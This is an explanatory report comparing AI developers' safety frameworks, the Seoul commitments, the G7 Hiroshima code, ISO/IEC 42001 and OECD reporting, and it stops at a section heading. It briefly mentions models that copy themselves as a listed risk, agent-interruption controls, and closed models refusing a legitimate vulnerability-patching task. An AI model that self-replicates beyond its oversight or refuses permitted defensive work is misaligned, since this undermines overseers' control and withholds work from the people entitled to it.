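# Company safety rules and international AI standards: what firms commit to when they rely on the G7 Hiroshima process and ISO

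## Company safety frameworks, codes of conduct and technical standards

AI developers make public commitments about safety by writing their own rules and by pointing to rules that others have agreed, and many do both. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI is also one of more than 50 organisations that have pledged to report on their AI practices under a scheme tied to a code of conduct from the G7 governments, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2026).

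That code (the Hiroshima code for short) and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its work with AI, are the two outside texts that matter most here. All these documents deal with "risk", and none of them is a law, but they differ in who wrote them and in what happens to a company that ignores them.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework sets out which severe risks an AI developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted it that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published such a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

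Most frameworks are built around risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the framework requires a stated action, such as stronger security or no release. To set a threshold, a company starts with a threat model, meaning a plausible way an AI system could lead to a catastrophe. The most common threat models involve help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. The company then decides how capable a model would have to be to make that threat realistic, and tests its models against that level. The tests must bring out the model's full capabilities, because a weak test could make a dangerous model look safe. When a model reaches the threshold, the company must apply the safeguards specified for that threshold. These usually include tighter protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which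 a thief could copy and run) and limits on what users can get out of the model. If the safeguards are not ready, the company is supposed to hold the model back.

OpenAI, for example, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches the "High" level if it meaningfully helps someone with only a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering process without a human. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI chose these levels, runs the process and decides what counts as sufficient.

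The other frameworks use similar terms but differ in substance. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Meta commits to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Microsoft uses qualitative judgement to sort models into low, medium, high and critical levels. xAI describes numerical thresholds that it "may utilize" but does not commit to using them. Cohere's framework covers malware and illegal discrimination, whereas most of the others focus on mass-casualty scenarios.

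A company can also rewrite its framework whenever it likes. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, beginning in September 2023. Four of them appeared between February and May 2026. Companies have a decent reason to make revisions, since the science of testing models moves quickly and a fixed rule would soon be useless. Still, anyone who wants to know what Anthropic has promised has to specify a date.

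### The Seoul commitments

A few companies wrote the first safety frameworks on their own initiative. On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a common text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which included the best-known American developers, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) reports that only three of the sixteen (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had already released detailed policies. Four more companies signed later.

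The commitments apply to "frontier AI", which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The full wording, of which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy, runs to eight numbered paragraphs. Three undertakings carry most of the weight:

- Each company would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025.
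- It would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how it chose them, and give specific examples.
- It would set out what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Where no safeguard can bring the risk back under the threshold, signatories promise to stop: they will neither build the model nor release it.

The other paragraphs cover how a company manages this work. Signatories agree to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They agree to assign staff and resources to the work, and to be open about it unless that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They also agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks. Finally, they agree to contribute to and take into account emerging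 best practice and international standards, though a company can take a standard into account without following it.

The promise not to develop or deploy is strong, but what it rules out depends entirely on the threshold, which each company sets for itself. Governments may have a say "as appropriate". Two companies could both keep the promise and release models that differ greatly in danger, because one set a higher threshold than the other. The signatories also kept the right to change their approach if they explain the change publicly. The text sensibly requires that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but it does not assign that assessment to anyone outside the company.

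In the UK government announcement, Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on advanced AI, welcomed the commitments but added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, said in the same announcement that he expected them to speed up the creation of shared standards. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), 27 nations agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risks, including AI assistance with biological and chemical weapons.

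The Seoul commitments are an odd hybrid because all signatories agree to the same external text, but mainly promise in it to write their own internal safety frameworks.

### Codes of conduct

Here, a code of conduct is a list of recommended actions that governments agree among themselves and then urge on organisations. The G7 consists of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, and the European Union also takes part (Crouse, 2023, *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*). Its leaders adopted the Hiroshima code on 30 October 2023, in a statement in which they "welcome" it (G7, 2023). Companies, universities, charities and public bodies can endorse it. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers its eleven actions as "voluntary guidance", and the leaders presented them as something to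 follow while governments work out more lasting rules. Each jurisdiction may put the actions into practice in its own way.

The leaders also promised to develop tools for monitoring whether organisations follow the code. The G7 gave that task to the OECD in 2024, under Italy's presidency (UK government, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting*, 2024). The result is the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire, also voluntary, that companies fill in about themselves and that the OECD publishes.

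### How ISO and IEC make a standard

A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets requirements or guidance for common use, and the process for producing one is much slower and more formal. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are standards bodies, where national delegations of experts agree technical standards. ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as ANSI in the United States, and each decides which technical committees to join. They can join as participating members, who vote, or as observing members, who can only comment. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, JTC 1/SC 42, dates from 2017, and ISO lists ANSI as its secretariat.

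A proposal for a new standard first goes to the committee for a three-month vote. A simple majority of participating members must approve it, and at least five must offer experts to work on it. Those experts, who come from industry, consumer groups, universities, charities and government, then write the drafts. ISO specifies that at this stage they act as independent experts and do not speak for their countries. Countries comment on the draft when it goes back to the committee, and every ISO member then gets three months to vote on it. To pass, the draft needs two-thirds of the committee's participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. A final yes-or-no ballot under the same rule takes two more months.

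The drafters are supposed to reach consensus before any of those last votes, which in ISO's procedures does not mean unanimity. Consensus "requires the resolution of substantial objections", according to Metanorma's copy of the ISO/IEC Directives, and resolving them takes time. Enterprise Engagement says a whole standard takes three years on average, while Anthropic went through eight versions of its safety framework in less time.

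A company cannot vote on a standard, though its employees may well help to write it. The public must pay to read the published text. IEC (2023) sells the 51-page ISO/IEC 42001 for 225 Swiss francs, and the copyright notice in ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) prohibits posting it on the internet without written permission. A journalist can read Meta's safety framework for free, but has to buy ISO/IEC 42001 to check what a company means when it invokes that standard.

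ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which means it covers how an organisation sets policy, assesses risk and corrects errors, not how safe a product must be. ISO (2023) describes it as a way of managing AI across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

### Certificates, accreditation and law

ISO publishes standards but does not certify organisations. Certification is a statement by an outside auditor, chosen by the organisation, that the organisation meets a standard within a stated scope. The phrase "certified by ISO" is therefore wrong, and ISO forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification. Complaints about a suspect certificate should go first to the body that issued it.

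Accreditation is official recognition that a certifying auditor is competent and impartial. A national accreditation body usually grants it after checking the auditor against another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. Since 1 January 2026, a single international authority has overseen accreditation worldwide, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. But accreditation is optional. An auditor without it may still issue certificates and, in ISO's view, may still be good. Two companies can therefore hold certificates for the same standard with quite different amounts of checking behind them.

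Unlike the texts above, a law applies whether or not a company agrees to it, and it can also change the status of those texts. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR quotes, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The company still chooses most of the wording, but the state requires it to follow the framework once it is published.

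| | Who wrote it | Who checks it | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company | The company, and any outsiders it invites | Criticism, unless a law obliges the company to comply |
| Code of conduct | Governments | Companies report on themselves if they choose to | Criticism |
| Standard | Experts, with national bodies voting | Nobody, until a company seeks a certificate or a contract or law requires one | Nothing by itself |
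| Certificate | An auditor, applying a standard | The auditor, at the company's request | The auditor can withdraw the certificate |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body, applying a standard for auditors | The accreditation body | The auditor can lose its recognition |
| Law | A legislature | Regulators and courts | Penalties or court orders |

### Timeline

- **September 2023.** Anthropic publishes the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
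- **30 October 2023.** G7 leaders welcome the Hiroshima code.
- **18 December 2023.** ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001.
- **21 May 2024.** Sixteen companies agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- **7 February 2025.** The OECD opens the Hiroshima reporting framework. The first round brings in 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.
- **28 May 2026.** The OECD launches version 2.0 of the questionnaire, with simpler questions and separate tracks for companies that build models and companies that only use them.
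- **29 September 2026.** Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign the White House accord, a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump called it "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the administration had announced no mechanism to enforce it.

### What a reference to an outside text promises

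Within three years, a large AI developer could publish its own safety framework, sign the Seoul commitments, submit a Hiroshima report, obtain an ISO certificate and make a White House pledge, and list all five on one web page as its commitments. These might be five layers of protection, as a reader would reasonably assume. But several may oblige the company to do little more than describe what it already does, or the firmest promise may be one the company wrote itself and can soon amend.

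The only way to tell is to examine each text separately and work out what a firm promises by citing it, and to whom.

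## How AI developers use outside standards

A company can use an outside standard in four ways. It can adopt the standard instead of writing its own rule, announce that its rules "align with" the standard, hire an auditor to certify that it meets the standard, or publish a report on how it applies the standard. Many companies do several of these. Google, for instance, has a safety framework, signed the Seoul commitments and files Hiroshima reports. How much outsiders learn depends on which of the four a company chooses, and they sometimes learn very little.

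### Putting an outside text in place of a company rule

The French developer Mistral AI promised to publish a safety framework by early 2025 when it signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. It had not done so by June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. For the index, a panel of experts graded nine AI developers on evidence the institute had collected, and ranked Mistral last.

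Mistral has instead signed the Seoul text and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In May 2026 it also joined the organisations that had pledged to report under the new version of the Hiroshima questionnaire (OECD, 2026). At the end of November, the OECD's list of published reports still did not include one from Mistral.

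These signatures show what Mistral accepts in general, but not at what point it would hold back a model. The Seoul text leaves each company to set its own thresholds, so outsiders can't see what limits a signatory without a framework has promised to respect. The EU code is more demanding. The passage that METR quotes requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Mistral may have defined such tiers without publishing them.

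The gap matters because Mistral's models are, by its own account, strong. In October 2026 Mistral presented its Large 4 model as "one of the world's strongest AI models for cybersecurity" and reported that it ranked in the top five of an independent index. In one of the index's tests, a model must reproduce a real software vulnerability and then patch it. Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, while several leading closed models scored near zero because they refused the task. Mistral argues, reasonably, that defenders often have to prove a flaw is real before they can fix it, and that a provider's refusals can hinder them. It had security specialists and state authorities probe the model before it released the weights.

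On 29 October, Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported the release of Mistral's Large 4. Customers can now run the model on their own servers and under their own policies, and Mistral cannot recall the copies. Most published frameworks set out what a developer will do about certain risks, including cyberattack. The release may have been a good decision, but as of June Mistral had published no threshold by which anyone could judge it.

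The main Chinese developers also have outside texts in place of their own frameworks, though these texts are mostly national. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. It lists all three as signatories of a shared text, the Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework, which asks companies to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines" and to run regular penetration tests. Of the three, only Z.ai also signed the Seoul commitments, under the name Zhipu.ai. MiniMax and 01.AI, also Chinese, joined the Seoul commitments after the summit, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists no framework from either.

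Chinese developers are also subject to binding rules, which require providers to remove unlawful content that their models generate, retrain the models where necessary and report to the authorities. The index's reviewers criticized leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". That is a bit harsh, since a company can't rewrite a law the way it can rewrite its own framework. Still, no one can tell from a duty to remove illegal content what Alibaba would do with a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

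### Claiming to "align with" an outside text

IBM also signed the Seoul commitments. It responded to them on 7 February 2025, shortly before the deadline, which was the summit in France. In *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025), IBM wrote that its governance framework and culture support responsible AI and align with the "core objectives" of the commitments.

The post mostly lists things IBM was already doing. It describes IBM's ethics principles, its systems for tracing data, and a four-step responsible-use guide for its Granite models, which runs from data preparation to feedback after release. It also describes IBM's partnerships: an alliance co-founded with Meta that had grown from 50 members to more than 140, a laboratory shared with MIT, and standards for recording where data comes from, which IBM wrote with 18 other businesses. Much of this work is useful, but IBM names no capability that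 would lead it to withhold a model, even though such thresholds were the core of what it had agreed to publish. METR therefore leaves IBM off its list of published frameworks and notes that the company summarised its existing practices.

When a company says its safety rules align with an outside standard, it is claiming that the two documents resemble each other, and it chooses the points of comparison. By aligning with "core objectives", IBM could leave out the specific undertakings. To test such a claim, an outsider has to compare the two texts clause by clause, which hardly anyone will do unless the company publishes its own comparison.

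In July 2026, with enforcement of the EU's AI Act approaching, OpenAI outlined how its work on safety, security and transparency matches the EU's code for general-purpose AI (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). OpenAI also sets its own thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, so a reader who doubts the alignment claim can still hold the company to those. IBM's post offers no comparable thresholds.

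#### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

The AI Seoul Summit also produced a looser form of alignment, the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024). Fourteen companies joined it on 22 May 2024, and Cisco became the fifteenth that August. The signatories "recognize" the Hiroshima code, a United Nations resolution on trustworthy AI and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments announced the day before the pledge. They undertake to work towards responsible AI development "in line with these initiatives".

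Adobe, Kakao and KT never signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but here they promised to work in line with them. It is hard to say what this pledge obliges anyone to do. Read strictly, it would require all three companies to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, but it could also be read as asking only for an effort in the same general direction.

The loose reading fits the rest of the text better. Under the paragraph on governance, companies are to have internal policies for identifying risks, feeding test results back into development and dealing with incidents. They are to consider the results of outside evaluations "where appropriate". The text does not mention thresholds or halting anything. Long passages concern investment, support for start-ups, professional training and services for vulnerable groups. These aims are respectable, but someone who saw only the headline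 could easily mistake the pledge for the same kind of safety commitment as the one from the day before.

Six of the fifteen signatories have since filed a Hiroshima report: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. None of the six Korean signatories (Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Naver, Samsung and SK Telecom) has. They broke no promise, because the reporting scheme did not exist in May 2024 and the pledge does not require reports. But a pledge to follow the Hiroshima code evidently isn't enough to make a company report under it.

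Samsung signed both Seoul texts, the Business Pledge and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and its record shows how easily the two are confused. On its *AI Ethics* page, the company counts the February 2025 announcement of its AI Safety Framework towards its commitments under the Business Pledge. Of the two texts, only the Frontier AI Safety Commitments asked for a published framework, and they also asked for thresholds for severe risks.

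Samsung's five-page *AI Safety Framework* contains no such thresholds. It covers AI that runs on consumer devices, which Samsung tests for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and resistance to attack, all sensible checks for a phone. Samsung also lists compliance with "international standards" as an aim but does not name any, so an outsider cannot look up what they require.

### Holding a certificate

To get a certificate, a company must be judged by someone outside it. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one for ISO/IEC 42001, in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. This means an auditor examined how Anthropic manages its AI work and was satisfied. IBM's statement about Seoul had no such outside check.

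The certificate can give a customer some confidence in a company's procedures, but it doesn't specify which abilities would stop a release. Anthropic's own policy has to specify those. A company with a certificate and no such policy would have audited procedures but no public limit for them to enforce.

### Reporting under an outside text

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all have safety frameworks and file Hiroshima reports. Each report is a dated account under the company's name that answers questions also put to other companies. This makes it more useful to outsiders than a claim of alignment with an outside standard. A thin answer to a set question is easier to spot than an awkward subject left out of a company's own post.

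The reports vary widely in length. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues for the Brookings Institution, lists 24 of the reports from 2025. Microsoft's runs to 60 pages, OpenAI's to 30 and Anthropic's to 10. The shortest, at nine pages, came from a German micro-business called Data Privacy and AI.

The OECD warns that it does not verify submissions before it publishes them, and that recognition under the scheme does not certify compliance with the Hiroshima code. Outsiders can therefore conclude from a company's Hiroshima report that it was willing to answer questions in public, but they have to judge for themselves whether the answers are true or good enough.

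### Which companies have a framework and which file reports

Comparing METR's list of published safety frameworks with the OECD's list of Hiroshima reports shows roughly which organizations write their own safety rules and which report under the G7's shared code of conduct.

| | Number | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and Hiroshima report | 6 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
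| Safety framework only | 6 | G42, Magic, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Hiroshima report only | 38 | 11 from Japan, 10 from France and 17 from elsewhere, among them Fujitsu, NTT, Salesforce and the Paris transport operator RATP |

The framework count comes from METR's December 2025 list. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment from the same month, also covers twelve companies. The report count includes everyone who had filed at least once by the end of November 2026. Because METR's list is nearly a year older, a company that published its first framework during 2026 would be in the wrong row.

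Of the fifty organisations in the table, only six both have a safety framework and have filed a report under the Hiroshima process. These six make up half of the companies with a framework, but only about one in seven of the organisations that report. A firm's participation in the Hiroshima process therefore doesn't mean that it has decided when to hold back a model.

Conversely, Meta and xAI have frameworks but have never filed a report. The Future of Life Institute records that Meta also declined to sign the EU code and that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

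A pledge to report is weaker still. Only about twenty of the more than fifty organisations that the OECD named in May 2026 had filed a report that year by the end of November. Amazon and SoftBank, which both reported in 2025, were among those that had not.

No Japanese company appears on METR's list. Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Rakuten and SoftBank have filed Hiroshima reports, so their answers to the shared questionnaire are their main public statements in this comparison. None of the Chinese developers discussed above appears on METR's list or among the companies that filed Hiroshima reports.

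### Why companies make different choices

Much of the difference depends on whether a company builds frontier models. RATP runs trains and buses, and Fayston Preparatory School, which has filed two Hiroshima reports, is a school in South Korea. A threshold for biological weapons would make no sense for either, because neither trains a model that could come close to reaching it. Organisations like these depend on the safeguards of whoever built the model, so they aren't evading responsibility when they use a shared text in place of a framework. By reporting on how they use AI, they arguably do more than anyone could expect of them.

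IBM, Samsung and several of the large Japanese firms are in between. They train models, but these do not compete with the most capable systems from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Such models fall outside the Seoul definition of frontier AI, so the lack of thresholds at these firms probably does the public little harm at present. The narrower complaint against IBM is that it signed a text calling for a framework on severe risks and then published something else.

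It could have met that promise with little effort. A company without a frontier model can state that it has none and specify the capability level at which it would start testing for severe risks. METR has drafted an example, called an AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI. Mistral has less excuse for lacking a framework, given what it reports about Large 4.

A company's customers and its place in the supply chain also affect how it uses outside standards. IBM sells to governments and to firms in banking, telecommunications and healthcare. These customers answer to their own regulators, and they are more likely to ask a supplier where its data came from and who is accountable for errors than about pathogens. A recognised standard or a public report lets the supplier answer many customers at once. Salesforce, which sells software to businesses, values the Hiroshima scheme for much the same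 reason. The OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* presents the scheme as a way to reduce fragmentation in AI governance and to compete on openness.

This may also explain why Microsoft and Google do nearly all of these things. They build frontier models and sell AI services to businesses around the world, so they face both sets of questions. Once a company has a framework and the staff to run it, filling in a questionnaire about its practices takes little extra work.

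Japan launched the Hiroshima process when it led the G7 in 2023, and Japanese organisations filed nine of the 25 reports in 2025. French organisations filed none that year, but ten reported in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and the OECD launched the new, simpler questionnaire in Paris. The simpler form must have helped smaller firms everywhere, but the size of the French increase suggests that companies also pay attention to which texts their own government is promoting.

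The Chinese developers have not filed Hiroshima reports, and the Future of Life Institute notes that none of them is based in a G7 country. That can't be the whole explanation, because Infosys from India and AI21 from Israel have both filed. A more likely explanation is that the Chinese developers have domestic rules to follow, a domestic text to sign, and little to gain at home from a G7 scheme.

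A government can also decide to rely less on voluntary texts. Japan's AI law currently allows the state only to investigate and give advice, according to the Japanese news report *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (日本時事新聞, 2026). On 11 November 2026, a government working group discussed a draft that would require companies with AI above a certain level of performance to take safety measures and report to the state. The state could enforce this duty through orders backed by penalties. If Japan adopts the draft, Japanese developers with models above that level will have to do more than describe their practices in a Hiroshima report.

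## What the Hiroshima code of conduct commits a firm to

The code of conduct behind the Hiroshima reports is eight pages long and free to read. The G7 governments use it to "call on" organisations that build the most advanced AI systems to take eleven actions "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks". A company that follows the code therefore starts by judging how risky its own systems are, and that judgment determines how much it has to do under each action.

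One general prohibition precedes the eleven actions. Organisations "should not" build or release advanced systems in ways that weaken democratic values, are particularly harmful to people or communities, help terrorists or criminals, or create "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". This is the closest thing in the code to a rule against releasing a dangerous model. But the G7 did not define "substantial" or appoint anyone to judge which risks qualify, so each company decides for itself.

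### The eleven actions

| Action | What a company should do | Wording that leaves room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release, using both its own testers and independent ones | "appropriate measures" |
| 2 | Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release | "where appropriate" |
| 3 | Publish each system's capabilities, limits and suitable uses | "sufficient transparency" |
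| 4 | Share information about risks and incidents with industry, governments, civil society and academia | "work towards" |
| 5 | Write, apply and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks | "where feasible" |
| 6 | Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders | "appropriate to the relevant circumstances" |
| 7 | Help users recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks | "where technically feasible" |
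| 8 | Give priority to research that reduces risks | "prioritize" |
| 9 | Give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education | "prioritize" |
| 10 | Help develop international technical standards and adopt them | "where appropriate" |
| 11 | Protect personal data and intellectual property, and manage the quality of training data | "appropriate" |

Most sentences addressed to companies use "should" or "are encouraged to". The word "commit" applies to companies under only three actions (1, 6 and 8), and even there it can be weak. Under Action 1, companies "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate", which a company could do just by discussing the risks at a meeting.

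The code's list of risks includes help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, discrimination, disinformation, and a chain reaction that could affect a whole city. Several also appear as threat models in company safety frameworks, but the code sets no risk threshold for any of them.

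Action 3 is the easiest for an outsider to check. Companies should publish a transparency report with every significant new release, covering the safety evaluations they ran, the model's important limitations, its effects on society and the results of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Anyone can notice when a company releases a major model without one. Action 6 is also fairly specific, but outsiders mostly have to rely on what the company tells them about its compliance. Companies should keep model weights in a secure environment with limited access, run a programme to detect threats from insiders and have a process for managing vulnerabilities.

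The wording is loose because the list of actions is, as the G7 described it, "a living document" to be updated as the technology changes, and because strict rules could hardly suit all the universities, charities and companies that may endorse it. As a result, a company can endorse all eleven actions without changing anything it does, as long as it considers its existing measures appropriate.

### What the code asks of companies on technical standards

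Action 10 only loosely connects the code to the work of ISO and IEC. The G7 encourages companies to help develop international technical standards and, "where appropriate", to use them. It suggests that standards would help in areas such as watermarking, testing methods, cybersecurity policies and public reporting. It does not name any standard, and ISO/IEC 42001 was not published until seven weeks after the code. A company could arguably satisfy Action 10 by sending an engineer to a standards committee, without adopting any standard.

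The OECD's current questionnaire, *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, makes the link more explicit. It mentions ISO/IEC 42001 in three places: as a possible basis for a company's risk categories, as a standard for assessing risks, and as a standard for governance policies. Companies tick a box to report that they use the standard. In the first two places, the OECD also lists the EU's code for general-purpose AI. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* covers the overlap between the questionnaire and the EU's rules.

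The OECD does not ask whether an auditor has certified the company against ISO/IEC 42001 or which parts of the business a certificate covers. A company certified for all its AI work and one that borrowed a few ideas from the standard could tick the same box. Following the Hiroshima code therefore doesn't commit a company to ISO/IEC 42001, and ticking the box is not equivalent to being certified.

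### Who may file a report

The G7 wrote the code for developers of advanced AI, but the OECD accepts reports from companies that only use such systems too. What matters is where the organisation is based. Under the OECD rules, its country must meet at least one of three conditions:

- It is a member of the OECD.
- It is a member of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that now works jointly with the OECD.
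- It adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, which contains the organisation's AI principles.

In May 2024 Japan launched a Friends Group for governments that back the Hiroshima process. Bogen and colleagues counted 57 countries and one region in January 2026, and by March the group had 66 members, according to *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group. CAIDP belongs to a parallel community of 38 partner organisations, and has also told the G7 that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights".

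A government's membership of the Friends Group doesn't make its country's companies eligible to report. Bogen and colleagues found that the OECD's conditions excluded organisations from 13 of the group's member countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. This complicates the previous section's comparison of frameworks and reports. G42, an Emirati company, has a safety framework but no Hiroshima report, and it may have been ineligible to submit one. Ineligibility doesn't explain why Meta and xAI, which also have frameworks, have no reports.

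### Filling in the questionnaire

The OECD tested a draft of its *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* with 20 organisations from 10 countries in the summer of 2024, then launched the first version in February 2025. That version had 39 questions under seven themes that together cover all of the code's eleven actions. Version 2.0 keeps the themes and has 31 numbered questions.

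| Theme | Actions in the code | Questions in version 1 | Questions in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Managing risks and securing information | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Transparency about AI systems | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Governance and handling of incidents | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 7, 10 | 2 | 2 |
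| Research and investment in safety | 1, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Benefits to society | 9 | 4 | 2 |

In version 1, companies answered almost everything in free text, with no length limit. Only one question, on whether the company uses incident reports to identify risks, had a yes-or-no field. The other questions were broad, including how the company defines and classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks", and how it decides through testing whether a model is fit to leave development.

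A company filing under version 2.0 first states whether it develops models, develops applications, deploys AI or does several of these. Each question has a label showing which roles it suits. For example, the question about sources of training data is meant mainly for model developers. Many questions offer a list of practices to tick and space to explain. Version 2.0 is not obviously shorter than version 1, because its numbered questions have more than forty lettered follow-ups, but ticking boxes is quicker than writing long answers. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that the work takes three to four hours, depending on how easily the company can gather the information.

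#### Thresholds

Question 1A is the most important addition for frontier developers. It concerns the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", may count as "unreasonable", and a footnote refers to the Seoul commitments. A developer with a safety framework can summarise its thresholds in its answer. A company without formal thresholds may instead describe how it makes decisions about severe risks. Because the OECD requires an answer but not a threshold, readers have to check whether a company has given thresholds or described its decision-making.

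#### AI agents

Version 2.0 also covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions with some independence, often using other software. Companies report whether they look for risks specific to agents, including those that arise when several agents interact. They also report whether they can interrupt an agent partway through a task or withdraw its permissions, and whether they tell users when a system is acting on their behalf, for example by making a purchase.

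A separate question covers everyday controls. A company can tick limits on what an agent may do, human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring, and logs of the agent's actions. If it has none of these controls, it can tick "Not currently implemented".

#### What a ticked box can mean

Some boxes are less informative. Under "safeguards that promote lawful data use", a company can tick boxes to claim that its training is a "non-consumptive use" of the data, or that it prepares data through a "transformative" process. These terms are part of the legal case for training on copyrighted work without permission. A company that ticks them is stating its side of a dispute, not describing any protection for authors. The same list includes a box for consulting or retaining an intellectual property lawyer.

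### What the OECD checks, and what a listing means

After a company submits its answers, OECD staff check that it is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. An answer can be "not applicable". The Canadian company TELUS Digital gave that answer for several sections of its first report because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Staff do not assess whether the answers are true or whether the practices are good. The company must attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD may request supporting information, which it will not publish.

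The OECD then publishes the report in full. Its HAIP (Hiroshima AI Process) Brand web page also shows the names, logos and reports of companies that have committed to the code and completed the questionnaire. The OECD states that a listing is neither an endorsement of a company's practices nor a certification that it complies with the code, but a customer who sees only the logo on an OECD page may mistake it for approval.

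The OECD may remove a company from the page for any of four reasons:

- The company turns out not to be based in an eligible country.
- It has not completed the questionnaire for more than a year.
- It fails to answer a request for further information in time.
- It has acted out of line with its report, or has given information that it did not believe to be accurate.

The last reason gives the scheme some force in principle. A company that reports independent testing before every release, and then skips it, could lose its listing. But because OECD staff don't check the substance of reports, someone outside the OECD, most likely a journalist, a researcher or an employee of the company, would have to discover this. The OECD could also choose not to remove the company.

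The yearly reporting rule is less strict in practice than it sounds. Under the OECD's conditions, companies "must" report at least every 12 months, but when the OECD announced version 2.0, it said that organisations "are invited to update their reports annually". SoftBank first reported in April 2025, and by the end of November 2026 it was about seven months late with its next report.

### What the first reports contained

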